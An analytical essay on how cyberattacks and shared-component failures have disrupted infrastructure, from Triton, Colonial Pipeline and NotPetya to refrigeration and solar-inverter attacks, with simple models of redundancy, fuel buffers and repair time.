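In 2017 an attacker tried to reprogram the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators called the malware Triton or Trisis. Weiss identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh and attributes the attack to Russian intelligence.

The safety system was a Triconex, made by Schneider Electric, with three processors. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that all three run the same program and vote on the result in every cycle. If one gives a different answer from the other two, the controller treats it as faulty and takes it out of service.

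Voting is a very good defence against random faults. Suppose each processor has a probability p of giving a wrong answer in some period, and the faults are independent. The vote goes wrong only if at least two processors are wrong in the same way, which has a probability of at most

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 0.001, this comes to about 0.000003, so the group is more than 300 times as reliable as one processor. The calculation fits the faults that engineers had in mind, such as an electrical disturbance that corrupts one processor's memory. It doesn't apply to programming mistakes, because all the processors run the same program.

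During the Triton attack, some of the safety controllers went into their safe state and shut the plant down. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes the security firm FireEye's explanation that "application code between redundant processing units failed a validation check", meaning that the processors compared their programs and found that they no longer matched. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that FireEye thought, with moderate confidence, that the attacker had shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

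The redundant processors caught an inconsistency, which was all they could detect. If the attacker had loaded the same harmful program into all three, the comparison would have found nothing wrong, and the processors would have voted unanimously to let the process run past its safe limits. Schneider Electric said in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* that a mistake in the malware had tripped the plant, and that the malware would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise.

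A successful reprogramming is a common-cause failure, meaning it can affect every identical processor at once, so a fourth or fifth would not have helped. A spring-operated pressure relief valve would have helped because it has no program to change.

The plant shut down twice, according to Weiss. Staff blamed the first shutdown on a malfunction and restarted the plant with the malicious program still on the engineer's workstation. They found the program only after the second shutdown, two months later. Workers at the smaller Polish heat plant similarly blamed a contractor for an attack in 2025. A safety system can stop the process, but if staff don't find out why it stopped, the attacker may get another chance.

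The ordinary precaution of keeping the controller's key switch in "Run" could also have stopped the attack, but the plant had left it in the position that allows program changes. Dragos says newer Triconex models were not vulnerable to this attack. *HatMan*, an analysis by the US government's ICS-CERT, found that attackers would need a different version of the malware for those models.

It is less clear how much damage the attack could have done. Weiss says the aim was to blow up the plant. Dragos was more cautious, because it had not received the files containing the replacement program and could not tell what the new instructions would do. For a plant to explode after its safety system is disabled, something else has to push the process into danger and any remaining protection has to fail.

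Dragos thought a shutdown would be much easier to cause than an explosion. Any noticeable change to a safety system makes staff distrust it, and they will stop the plant while they investigate. To cause damage, the attacker has to know where in that plant's process removing a safety limit would lead to an uncontrolled state that no mechanical protection would stop. Dragos considered that knowledge "likely not possible to obtain through purely network espionage means".

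Even a safe shutdown can be disruptive. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a power plant whose turbine stopped when one of its three safety controllers failed, although the design should have tolerated that. Engineers have to decide how readily such a system should stop the machine. Stopping at the first doubt makes sense for a petrochemical plant, but a power station that does the same cuts off supply, which an attacker who wants only disruption could exploit.

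### Compressors in an Israeli food plant

In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to a food processing plant in Israel where the cold rooms were warming up. They expected a mechanical fault but found that someone had changed the settings and safety limits and replaced the password on the central controller, so staff could not undo the changes. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, attributed the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a group it says the Iranian state directs.

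The plant had two refrigeration systems. On the older one, the attackers had changed only the settings, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, they had also erased the controller's record of which wire led to which sensor, valve and motor, so the engineers had to trace every wire by hand. The attackers had also overridden some valves. Relief valves vented the plant's carbon dioxide refrigerant, but three compressors were destroyed, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*.

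According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, liquid refrigerant had flooded the compressors. Compressors squeeze gas, and liquid breaks them because it hardly compresses. The replacements did not match the old compressors, so the engineers had to rework the whole system, which took most of a week. Spares of the same model on site would have shortened the repair. Having two systems helped a little because one came back early, but the attackers had reached both through the company's network.

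Losing three compressors is minor compared with a power cut, but specialists took notice because of what the attackers knew. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review by the Russian security firm's industrial team, describes the attackers' knowledge of refrigeration design and its weak points as considerable and unexpected. The attackers gave the equipment ordinary commands in a combination that no competent operator would choose, and used no malicious software on the controllers themselves.

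### ZionSiphon, a weapon that deleted itself

The makers of ZionSiphon apparently wanted to do much worse damage. The security firm Darktrace analysed this malicious program in April 2026 and found that it targeted Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. It contained functions meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, and SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* reports a hidden message about poisoning a population. The Hacker News' *Researchers detect ZionSiphon malware* (2026) reports that someone first uploaded a copy to a public malware database on 29 June 2025, days after the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran.

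The program could not have poisoned anyone. It checks whether it is on an Israeli water plant's computer before acting, and an error in that check makes it delete itself everywhere. Even without the error, it could not have raised the chlorine, because the function meant to do so only adds text to a settings file, and the parts meant to communicate with industrial equipment are incomplete. Help Net Security notes that the only working component is the one that spreads the program on USB drives.

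DomainTools' *ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts?* raises the possibility that ZionSiphon was at least partly propaganda, meant to make its developers look capable of an attack they could not carry out. An unfinished draft of working malware would look much the same. ZionSiphon is not evidence that water plants can withstand attack, because it never reached a plant's controls.

### Engineering knowledge as the scarce ingredient

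Help Net Security argues from the food plant and ZionSiphon that most attacks on industrial plants have ended as nuisances because engineering knowledge is scarcer than access. Both sets of attackers wanted to break something in Israel, and the main difference was that only one understood the machinery. Thousands of industrial controllers are open to the internet, and sending them commands has been easy for years, but knowing which command will wreck the equipment takes experience that few hackers have.

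The best-informed attacks support this. Stuxnet's makers knew the speed at which an Iranian rotor would burst. Kaspersky's review also describes fast16, a program from 2005 that researchers only recently discovered. It slightly changed the results of engineering simulations, including simulations of nuclear explosions, so that engineers would unknowingly get wrong answers. Kaspersky called many modern attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy" by comparison.

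Causing a disruption takes less knowledge than causing physical damage. In January 2024 attackers interfered with the heating controllers of a Ukrainian energy company, and more than 600 apartment buildings went without heat for about two days in freezing weather, according to SANS. The boilers and pipes still worked afterwards. If 150 people lived in each building, residents spent 4.3 million person-hours without heat, more than the total without power in the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015.

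The argument overlooks the difference between general and site-specific engineering knowledge. Connecting any large generator to the grid out of step damages it, and liquid ruins almost any gas compressor. An attacker can learn such facts from textbooks, or perhaps from an AI model, and reuse them at many sites. Finding out which valve in a particular plant has no mechanical protection behind it takes new work for each plant, unless the plants are copies of one another.

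### Seven hundred French fridges

Shop refrigerators are nearly copies of one another. On 11 October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 commercial sites in France, mostly supermarkets but also butchers, food factories and a slaughterhouse. They turned up the temperature overnight. By morning the food had spoiled and at least 15 fires had broken out, according to The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026). One supermarket owner estimated the national cost at tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran called the accusation baseless, according to WBJB's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

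This attack did physical damage, spoiling food and burning shops. Earlier attacks had each hit a single plant, but this one hit many sites. It took hardly any engineering, because heating a freezer to 50°C ruins the food in any shop. Many of the controllers were old models, open to the internet, that no longer received security updates. On 2 November a second wave hit more than 100 sites in several European countries through the same weakness. Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) quotes a Belgian news agency as saying that the attackers had switched the units to defrost mode, which warms them to melt the ice.

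The attackers had the same general knowledge at every site but probably no local knowledge, so the results varied. About one French site in 47 had a fire. At a butcher's shop in Athens, the attackers sent the controller a setting of 150°C, but the meat survived, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) adds that the October campaign hit several small hydroelectric plants, where the French cybersecurity agency described the effects as "moderate". This may be because turbines differ more from site to site than freezers do, but the agency has not given details.

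Central management protected some shops. All 23 stores of the Swedish chain ICA that the second wave hit had equipment connected outside the chain's own network, according to HeadTopics' *European supermarkets hit by second wave of fridge cyberattacks*. These shops were more exposed because their own set-ups were less secure. Diversity helps only if most of the different set-ups are hard to break into.

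Shoppers lost little, because they could go to another shop. French blood banks, which the second wave also affected, moved some of their blood to other cold storage. The redundancy that limited the harm in these attacks was therefore outside the places that the attackers hit. It did not help a shop owner whose freezers had all warmed up together and spoiled the meat. The total cost was still less than a thousandth of GovAI's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

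### Why this limit is separate from redundancy

An attack on a machine is likely to fail if the attackers lack engineering knowledge, while redundancy reduces the effect of an attack that succeeds. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the attack appears from outside to have done nothing. ZionSiphon failed because its makers could not write it properly, and it would have failed just as completely against a country with only one water plant. At Natanz, the attackers had all the knowledge they needed, but spare centrifuges kept uranium enrichment going.

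The need for knowledge limits attackers less once somebody has worked out how to break a type of machine, because they can put that knowledge into a program and pass it on. Dragos warned of this when it called Triton's methods a blueprint for others. Spare machines keep limiting the damage even after attackers have learned everything about them, until the attackers find something that all the machines share. In the cost model, knowledge is the effort per distinct design, so attackers only have to learn how to break a hundred identical freezers once.

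ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* argues in its title for a limit built into the machine itself. A separate thermostat that cuts the power to an overheating freezer works even against an expert attacker and even if every shop has the same model, provided that nobody can change it over the network. Retrofitting one means sending a technician to every shop. Stephan Moelans, whose company installs refrigeration for Belgian supermarkets, had been working on his customers' units since the October attack and said that a full repair required physical changes to them. The second wave came three weeks later, before the work was done.

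## Colonial Pipeline: a system with few substitutes

When the French supermarkets' freezers failed, shoppers went to another shop. Drivers in the south-eastern United States had fewer options in May 2021, when Colonial Pipeline shut the line that supplied almost half of the East Coast's fuel. Criminals had locked the company's office computers, but investigators found no sign that the criminals had accessed the equipment that moves the fuel.

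### How fuel reaches the East Coast

Colonial's system has about 5,500 miles of pipe and runs from Houston, on the Gulf Coast, to New Jersey. It carries about 2.5 million barrels (a little over 100 million gallons) of gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and heating oil a day, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021). That is about 45% of the fuel the East Coast uses.

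Even at full capacity, East Coast refineries could meet less than 15% of local demand for gasoline and diesel, according to *Colonial pipeline outage in the United States underscores risks to energy supplies*, a commentary from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, said the pipeline had become so important because it was reliable and the cheapest way to move fuel. For the same reasons, nobody had much incentive to keep an alternative on standby.

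A smaller pipeline runs from the Gulf Coast to Washington, DC, and can carry 720,000 barrels a day. Barges and tankers can deliver about 800,000 barrels a day to the southern part of the East Coast. Together these routes could have replaced about 60% of Colonial's flow if both had been empty, but the smaller pipeline was already nearly full. Ships can supply ports such as Savannah and Norfolk but not inland cities such as Atlanta. Tankers from Europe take at least ten days to arrive, and the Jones Act allows only American-flagged ships to carry goods between American ports.

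Trucks are a poor substitute for the pipeline over long distances. A large tanker truck holds about 9,000 gallons, so one day of Colonial's flow would fill about 11,000 of them. A round trip from Houston to Atlanta takes about three days, so moving that much fuel every day, even only as far as Atlanta, would take more than 30,000 trucks.

### The shutdown of May 2021

On the morning of Friday 7 May, Colonial's staff discovered ransomware, malicious software that scrambles files so criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. A group called DarkSide had copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data and locked the office systems. The group had got in through an old remote-access account that should no longer have been active.

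The control-room supervisor stopped the pipeline that morning because nobody knew whether the intruders had also reached the operational technology. Blount later told senators that even a one percent chance of that made it "worth shutting the pipeline system down" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). By the time of the hearing, a month after the attack, investigators had found no evidence of intruders in the pipeline's controls, and Blount said DarkSide did not usually attack such systems.

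Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million on the Saturday, and the Justice Department later recovered most of the bitcoins. The criminals' unlocking tool worked imperfectly, and although Colonial's backups were good, going through them took days. Some smaller lines were running by Monday, and the main system restarted on Wednesday afternoon, about five and a half days after it stopped. The whole system had stopped only once before, for a couple of hours as the year 2000 began.

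### Why stations ran dry while the region still had fuel

Nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, according to Senator Josh Hawley, but the East Coast as a whole was far from running out. Colonial would have delivered at most about 14 million barrels of all fuels in five and a half days, and the region had 64 million barrels of gasoline alone in storage a week before the attack.

A simple calculation gives the buffer time, meaning how long stored fuel lasts when a supply route closes:

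buffer time = stock ÷ (daily use − daily deliveries by other routes).

According to the IEA, the 64 million barrels were about 20 days of normal use, which implies that drivers used 3.2 million barrels a day. If no gasoline had arrived from anywhere, the stock would have lasted 20 days. If Colonial's share of gasoline was the same 45% as its share of all fuel, the other routes were still bringing in 1.76 million barrels a day, and the stock would have lasted

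64 ÷ (3.2 − 1.76) ≈ 44 days.

Stations ran dry within days, so the regional figure is misleading. It includes gasoline in New England, which drivers in North Carolina could not buy. The states from Virginia to Florida, which have hardly any refineries, held only 23.8 million barrels, 9% below the five-year average. Some of that was unusable because pumps cannot draw the last of the fuel from a storage tank.

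Panic buying made the biggest difference to how long local stocks lasted. Without new deliveries, a hypothetical city that uses 100 truckloads of gasoline a day and has 600 in storage would run out in six days, or sooner if panic buying raised demand.

| Truckloads arriving by other routes each day | Buffer at normal demand | Buffer if drivers buy twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 days | 3 days |
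| 40 | 10 days | 3.8 days |
| 70 | 20 days | 4.6 days |

At normal demand, good alternatives to the pipeline more than triple how long fuel stocks last. When drivers buy twice as much, the same alternatives add less than two days because they can't expand to meet the extra demand. The extra buying stops once drivers have filled their tanks, but stations may have run out by then.

Panic buying moves fuel from stations' tanks into drivers' own, where nobody else can use it, but doesn't increase how much drivers burn. If 30 million drivers had each bought five extra gallons, they would have taken 150 million gallons, about a day and a half of Colonial's flow. Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in queues.

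Governments tried to speed up deliveries. By 9 May federal regulators had relaxed the limits on fuel truckers' driving hours in 17 states and the District of Columbia, and other waivers let trucks carry heavier loads. These measures helped move fuel from storage to stations, where much of the problem lay, but could do little to replace the pipeline.

A longer closure would have caused shortages of other fuels too. The East Coast had more than a month of diesel in storage, but it normally keeps less than two weeks of jet fuel. Although the pandemic had cut air travel, some flights had to divert because regional airports were short of fuel. Refiners on the Gulf Coast were also running out of places to send their fuel, since the two pipelines take 25–30% of their output. Several had already cut production. Fuel in a pipeline moves at about five miles an hour, so the EIA expected some places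 to rely on stored fuel for several days after the restart.

### A long line can still be a single line

Colonial's system crosses a large part of the country, but its length gave customers no protection. A city at the far end gets fuel only if every section before it works. If a line has n sections, and each independently has a probability p of failing in some period, the chance that at least one of them fails is

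1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a line has 50 sections and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 39%. Adding sections raises that chance, while spare pumps at a station make a total failure there less likely.

Part of the route has two pipes side by side, and two accidents in 2016 show how the second pipe can help. In September a leak in Alabama closed Line 1, which carries gasoline. Colonial had to build a 500-foot bypass and took 12 days to restore the line, while parts of the Southeast ran short of gasoline, as EIA's *Pipeline shutdown disrupts gasoline supply in the Southeast* reported at the time. On 31 October a crew working on the same line hit it with an excavator and started a fire. That night Colonial restarted the parallel Line 2, which usually carries diesel and jet fuel, according to the EIA.

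An accident on the first pipe would at least have left the second carrying diesel and jet fuel. In 2021 both stopped together because one company ran them and could not trust its computers. This was a common-cause failure, even though the shared cause was only doubt about the controls. The smaller pipeline to Washington kept running because it belongs to another company, but malware that spreads between companies might have shut it down too.

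A few critical substations may be similar choke points in a power grid. In oil, a spare route can become a choke point once it is in full use. After the war with Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Saudi Arabia relied on a cross-country pipeline to the Red Sea that carried up to 7 million barrels a day. In September the government closed the pipeline as a precaution after an attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *What does the closure of Saudi-Arabia's East-West pipeline mean for gas prices?*, a copy of an ABC News story. Officials expected it to be mostly out of service for weeks. Exports through it had been about 5% of the world's oil supply, and no third route was that large.

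### Shutting down as a precaution

Blount's one percent argument is weaker than it sounds if he meant it as a rule. Suppose p is the chance that intruders control the pipeline, L is the harm they would then do, and C is the harm of shutting it down. Shutting down is worth it if

p × L > C.

With p at 1%, L has to be more than 100 times C. A pause of a few hours easily meets this condition, because C is tiny and a burst gasoline pipeline can kill people. The condition is much harder to meet for a closure of several days that empties thousands of stations. The supervisor's decision on Friday morning was therefore almost certainly right, and the harm came from how long Colonial needed to restart.

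Doubt about the controls explains only some of that time. Blount said the company probably did not know for days whether the intruders had reached the controls. He also said it had to restore certain critical office systems, which he did not name, before it could run the pipeline safely. The company was still restoring seven finance systems in June, so the pipeline evidently did not need them to run.

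Manual operation helped only a little. Staff ran small sections by hand but judged that repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole system that way. Blount added that many of the people who once operated pipelines manually had retired. Colonial still had some of them in 2021 and will presumably have fewer each year.

Dragos noted of Triton that an attacker can stop a process just by making its operators distrust their controls. DarkSide apparently knew nothing about pumping fuel and was after money, but it probably caused more disruption than Russian military hackers did in Ukraine. The person-hours lost are hard to count because drivers with full tanks lost nothing. If one in fifty of the 50 million people the pipeline serves had gone without fuel for two days, the total would have been 48 million person-hours, more than ten times the highest estimate for the 2015 blackouts.

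### Why the pipeline came back quickly

The attack did no physical damage, so Colonial had nothing to repair in the field. Employees drove more than 29,000 miles along the route looking for damage, in case someone had also attacked the pipe, and found none. Others read pressure gauges by hand, which let the company keep the line under pressure and restart it sooner. Colonial restored the whole system in less than half the time it had needed to recover from one leak in 2016.

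In the invented city, if other routes brought 40 loads a day and drivers stayed calm, the ten-day buffer would easily cover a closure of five and a half days but would run out during one of 12 days. When a system has few substitutes, whether an attack disrupts it or physically damages it can decide whether the stocks last. If a cyberattack destroyed the motors at several pumping stations, repairs would probably take far longer than for a leak, because crews can build a bypass from ordinary pipe but large motors may have to be made to order.

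### Safeguards and substitutes since 2021

Before the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport security, had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines. Colonial had put off a voluntary review because of the pandemic and an office move. Because the review consisted mostly of questions, Blount doubted it would have found the forgotten account.

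TSA has since made security measures compulsory through emergency directives. *Renewal with revision to the Security Directive (SD) Pipeline-2021-02 series* (TSA, 2024) requires companies to separate their networks so that a break-in on the office side doesn't interrupt the pipeline, and to list the ways each side depends on the other. If Colonial had been confident of that separation in 2021, it might not have needed to shut down the pipeline. TSA (2026) said in a January filing that every operator under the directives had an approved security plan. The directives focus on the top 100 operators, which carry 85% of the country's pipeline oil and gas.

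An approved plan is weaker evidence of resilience than a pipeline that keeps running through an attack. The plans are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Colonial could now keep running through one, or whether it developed the broader ability to operate manually that Blount said it would consider.

The rules also rest on temporary powers. TSA proposed a permanent version in November 2024, covering 115 pipeline systems, but had not finished it by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). A separate rule would require companies in all critical sectors to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. It was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

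Substitutes for the pipeline have changed less. In September 2026 the owner of the Laurel Pipeline began sending Midwestern fuel east to Pennsylvania and New York, adding as much as 80,000 barrels a day, according to *Is the Refinery Crisis Really A Pipeline Crisis?*, a paper from the Institute for Energy Research, which campaigns for more pipelines. That is about 3% of Colonial's flow, and it goes to the Northeast, which already had ports and refineries.

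The war with Iran has reduced gasoline exports from Europe and eastern Canada to the East Coast. The government has waived the Jones Act three times in 2026 so that foreign ships can carry fuel between American ports. In August, according to Energy Musings' *Phillips 66 Message For The Jones Act* (2026), every tanker that met the Act's rules was in use or in dry dock. If Colonial had shut down again that month, any extra tankers would have had to be foreign.

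## NotPetya, Viasat and CrowdStrike: one shared component, thousands of sites

A map showed that much of the East Coast depended on Colonial's pipeline, but companies in different countries can rely on the same software update service or satellite operator without knowing it. In the NotPetya (2017), Viasat (2022) and CrowdStrike (2024) incidents, a failure in one such shared component stopped tens of thousands of machines or more within hours. Few of the machines had lasting damage, but repairs took days or weeks because people had to do most of them one at a time.

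### NotPetya and the accounting program

In 2017 many companies that paid taxes in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc. Hackers from Sandworm, the Russian group behind the Ukrainian blackouts, broke into the servers that sent out the program's updates. This gave them a hidden way into thousands of customers' computers. On 27 June they used this access to release NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data whether or not the victim paid.

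NotPetya then copied itself from computer to computer, partly by using passwords taken from machines it had already infected. According to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), it took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. Many international companies had a Ukrainian office on the same network as their other offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on one computer in Odesa, and that was enough to infect its offices and ports around the world.

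The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide cost, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to WIRED. WIRED lists losses for six large companies, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck, that total about $2.3 billion. All other victims would have to account for the remaining $7.7 billion, and the White House has not published its calculation. The estimate is plausible because most companies never disclose such losses, but it is closer to an informed guess than a sum of reported losses. Even at $10 billion, the cost would be a tenth of GovAI's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

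Maersk's fleet has nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to a case study from Columbia SIPA (2022). Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) recounts that the ships' own systems still worked, but at some ports the gates would not open and nobody could tell where each container should go. NotPetya disrupted 17 of the company's 76 terminals. Staff took bookings by phone and personal email, and Maersk's chairman later said that volume had fallen by only about 20%. Business Knowledge's *Maersk’s NotPetya Meltdown* puts the company's loss at $250 million to $300 million.

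### Live copies and offline copies

A large Windows network depends on domain controllers, servers that hold a directory of the network and decide which users can open which systems. Maersk had about 150 of them around the world, and they constantly copied changes from one another, so if a fire destroyed one, the others still had the full directory. This looked safe enough that Maersk kept no separate backup of the directory, although it had backups of almost all its other servers that were three to seven days old.

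NotPetya wiped every connected domain controller. They all ran the same software and accepted the same administrators' passwords, so whatever could erase one could erase the rest. As in the common-cause calculation for pumps, the shared cause set a minimum risk, which going from four copies to 150 did not lower.

One copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, according to Bekker (2018). The Ghana office's connection was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the drive to Britain by plane.

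How lucky was Maersk? Suppose each of the 150 servers had an independent 1% chance of being offline at any given moment. The chance that at least one of them was offline during the attack would be

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

If each server were offline only 0.1% of the time, the chance would fall to about 14%, so more reliable offices would have made Maersk's directory less likely to survive.

A live copy is up to date and can take over immediately when a server breaks, but it has to stay connected, so a destructive command can reach it too. An offline copy takes hours to load and is always somewhat out of date, but no command can reach it while it is disconnected. A company that makes one every night loses at most a day's changes, and keeping some older ones helps if intruders altered the data weeks before anyone noticed. Saved copies also help restore control equipment, and the smaller Polish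 heat plant and the town of Braham both recovered quickly by reloading their PLC programs this way.

### Viasat and the wind turbines

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe stopped working. The European Union, Britain and the United States later blamed Russia. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), intruders got into the network that staff used to manage the modems and sent ordinary management commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. The largest group went offline within about 45 minutes.

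The damage from the Viasat attack stayed within one section of the network, which served mainly homes. Government customers on the same satellite kept their connections because they were in a separately managed section. E-ISAC and SANS had suggested a similar division for control rooms after the 2015 blackout in Ukraine.

The German manufacturer Enercon used the modems to monitor and control 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 GW, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022). Enercon said only that the turbines were in central Europe, though people often describe them as German. The turbines kept generating. In a statement that Evwind published, Enercon said they had switched to automatic mode and grid operators could still reduce their output.

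The turbines could do this because each one has its own controller, which measures the wind and adjusts the machine. The attackers cut the satellite link that Enercon's service staff used to monitor the turbines and restart them after a fault, but the controllers kept working, and the grid operators evidently had other connections that still worked.

SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the solar industry's association commissioned from the consultancy DNV, states instead that many wind plants without a backup link shut down. Enercon's account could be wrong, because the company had some reason to reassure its customers and had just lost remote monitoring of the turbines. But if the turbines had been running at half their capacity, a mass shutdown would have removed 5.5 GW from the grid, about twice the 2.66 GW that Europe lost when two French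 nuclear plants stopped in 2023. Grid operators would certainly have noticed.

Both accounts could be partly true if turbines stopped one by one. If, for illustration, each turbine needed a restart once a month, about 190 would have stopped every day. If crews took two days to reach each one, almost 7% of the turbines would have been idle at any time. Turbines lose almost no output in a short communications failure, but they can lose more in a long one as faults build up faster than crews can clear them.

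By 22 March, almost four weeks after the attack, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April it had reconnected over 95% of the turbines by replacing the modems or switching to mobile networks, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. Many of the farms had no backup link. Viasat said a factory reset could revive the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was quicker.

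### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, a shared component failed without an attack. CrowdStrike, which sells a security program that watches computers for intruders, sent its customers' Windows machines a file describing new threats. The file made the program look for information that did not exist. Because the program runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

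CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states had system problems. Planes already in the air landed normally because American air traffic control kept working.

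Power and water supplies also continued. The PLCs that run pumps and breakers do not use Windows. Control-room computers often do, but utilities tend to keep them off the internet and test updates before installing them. The outage was a weak test of infrastructure because the faulty file mostly went to office machines. An equally faulty update to a widely used control-room program would be a harder test.

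Most machines needed a simple manual repair. Somebody had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file, often after typing in a long recovery key for an encrypted disk. Some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of Windows machines running its software were back online by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July.

### Breaking by broadcast and repairing by hand

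| | NotPetya, 2017 | Viasat, 2022 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component | an accounting program's updates, then companies' internal networks | the management network of a satellite service | a security program's updates |
| Machines affected | about 49,000 at Maersk alone | about 30,000 modems | 8.5 million computers |
| Speed | seconds to hours within a company | most within about 45 minutes | 78 minutes |
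| Physical damage | none to ships or cranes | modems that a reset could revive | none |
| Recovery | about ten days for Maersk's computers | 54 days for 95% of the turbines' links | about six days for 97% |

In all three cases one action broke thousands of machines, and in doing so it also broke the connection through which technicians would normally have repaired them. The time to recover then depends on the number of people available:

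repair time = number of machines × time per machine ÷ number of technicians.

If each CrowdStrike repair took 15 minutes, fixing all 8.5 million computers took about 53,000 forty-hour weeks of work. Most customers still recovered in days because thousands of companies had their own technicians making the repairs. Enercon had far fewer sites to repair, but they were remote, each needed new equipment, and one company's service teams had to visit them. It reconnected about 22 wind farms a day. At that rate, ten times as many farms would have taken a year and a half.

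Geographic distribution works against defenders when an attacker can reach every site with one command, because repair crews still have to travel to the sites.

### Suppliers with access to physical equipment

Utilities share suppliers of firewalls, control software and maintenance. In May 2023 attackers hit 22 Danish energy companies, first through a flaw in one manufacturer's firewalls. According to SolarPower Europe, Denmark's emergency team for critical sectors used sensors across the industry to recognise that the attacks were coordinated, and helped the companies stop them before services failed on any scale.

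Maintenance firms have more direct access to the equipment. In March 2022 attackers got into the office systems of Nordex, which makes and services wind turbines. A separate attack hit Deutsche Windtechnik, a large service company. Both firms immediately cut their remote connections to the turbines, which kept running. Colonial's precautionary shutdown stopped the flow of fuel, but a wind farm can keep generating power for weeks without its maintenance link.

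So far, though, these cases show only that equipment with local control can cope with losing its connection. A turbine that stops on its manufacturer's command will also stop if an intruder on the manufacturer's server sends the same command. The attackers who disabled the Viasat modems destroyed the connection they would have needed to send the turbines harmful commands. As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet used a supplier's access to switch off a large amount of generating capacity.

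### Cloud-managed solar inverters

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it to the alternating current that the grid uses. Most new inverters also connect to the manufacturer's servers, so owners can watch their output on a phone and the manufacturer can install updates or change settings. Raymaker and colleagues counted solar devices that anyone could reach directly over the internet, but an inverter behind a well-protected home router still takes instructions from its manufacturer's servers.

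Europe had around 337 GW of solar capacity in 2024, according to SolarPower Europe, and 65% of it was on roofs. DNV used 3 GW as the threshold for a serious problem because the European grid keeps about that much power in reserve for sudden losses. It estimated that losing more than 10 GW would probably set off a cascade, but said the exact figure needed more research.

The table is based on DNV's figures for inverters shipped to Europe between 2015 and 2023, and on DNV's assumption that a manufacturer can reach 70% of its inverters. The last two columns show how much power a manufacturer, or someone who broke into its servers, could switch off in two kinds of weather.

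| Manufacturer | Shipped (GW) | Reachable (GW) | Running at 10% of capacity (GW) | Running at 50% of capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (China) | 114 | 80 | 8.0 | 40 |
| Sungrow (China) | 54 | 38 | 3.8 | 19 |
| SMA (Germany) | 30 | 21 | 2.1 | 11 |
| SolarEdge (Israel) | 25 | 18 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Fronius (Austria) | 17 | 12 | 1.2 | 6 |

Any of the five could remove more than 3 GW on a sunny day, but only Huawei and Sungrow could in dull weather. The Polish farms that attackers hit in 2025 had a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW.

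The 70% assumption may be too high for large solar farms, where manufacturers usually lose direct access once the plant is running. If manufacturers could reach only rooftop systems, and 70% of those were online, the share would fall to about 46%, but Huawei could still reach 52 GW. However, DNV thinks more than 90% of small systems are online.

Buying inverters from several manufacturers does not help if the inverters all connect to the same service. Solarman, an independent platform for managing solar systems remotely, has access to about 200 GW of solar capacity. The security firm Bitdefender found flaws that would have let an intruder take over any account on the platform.

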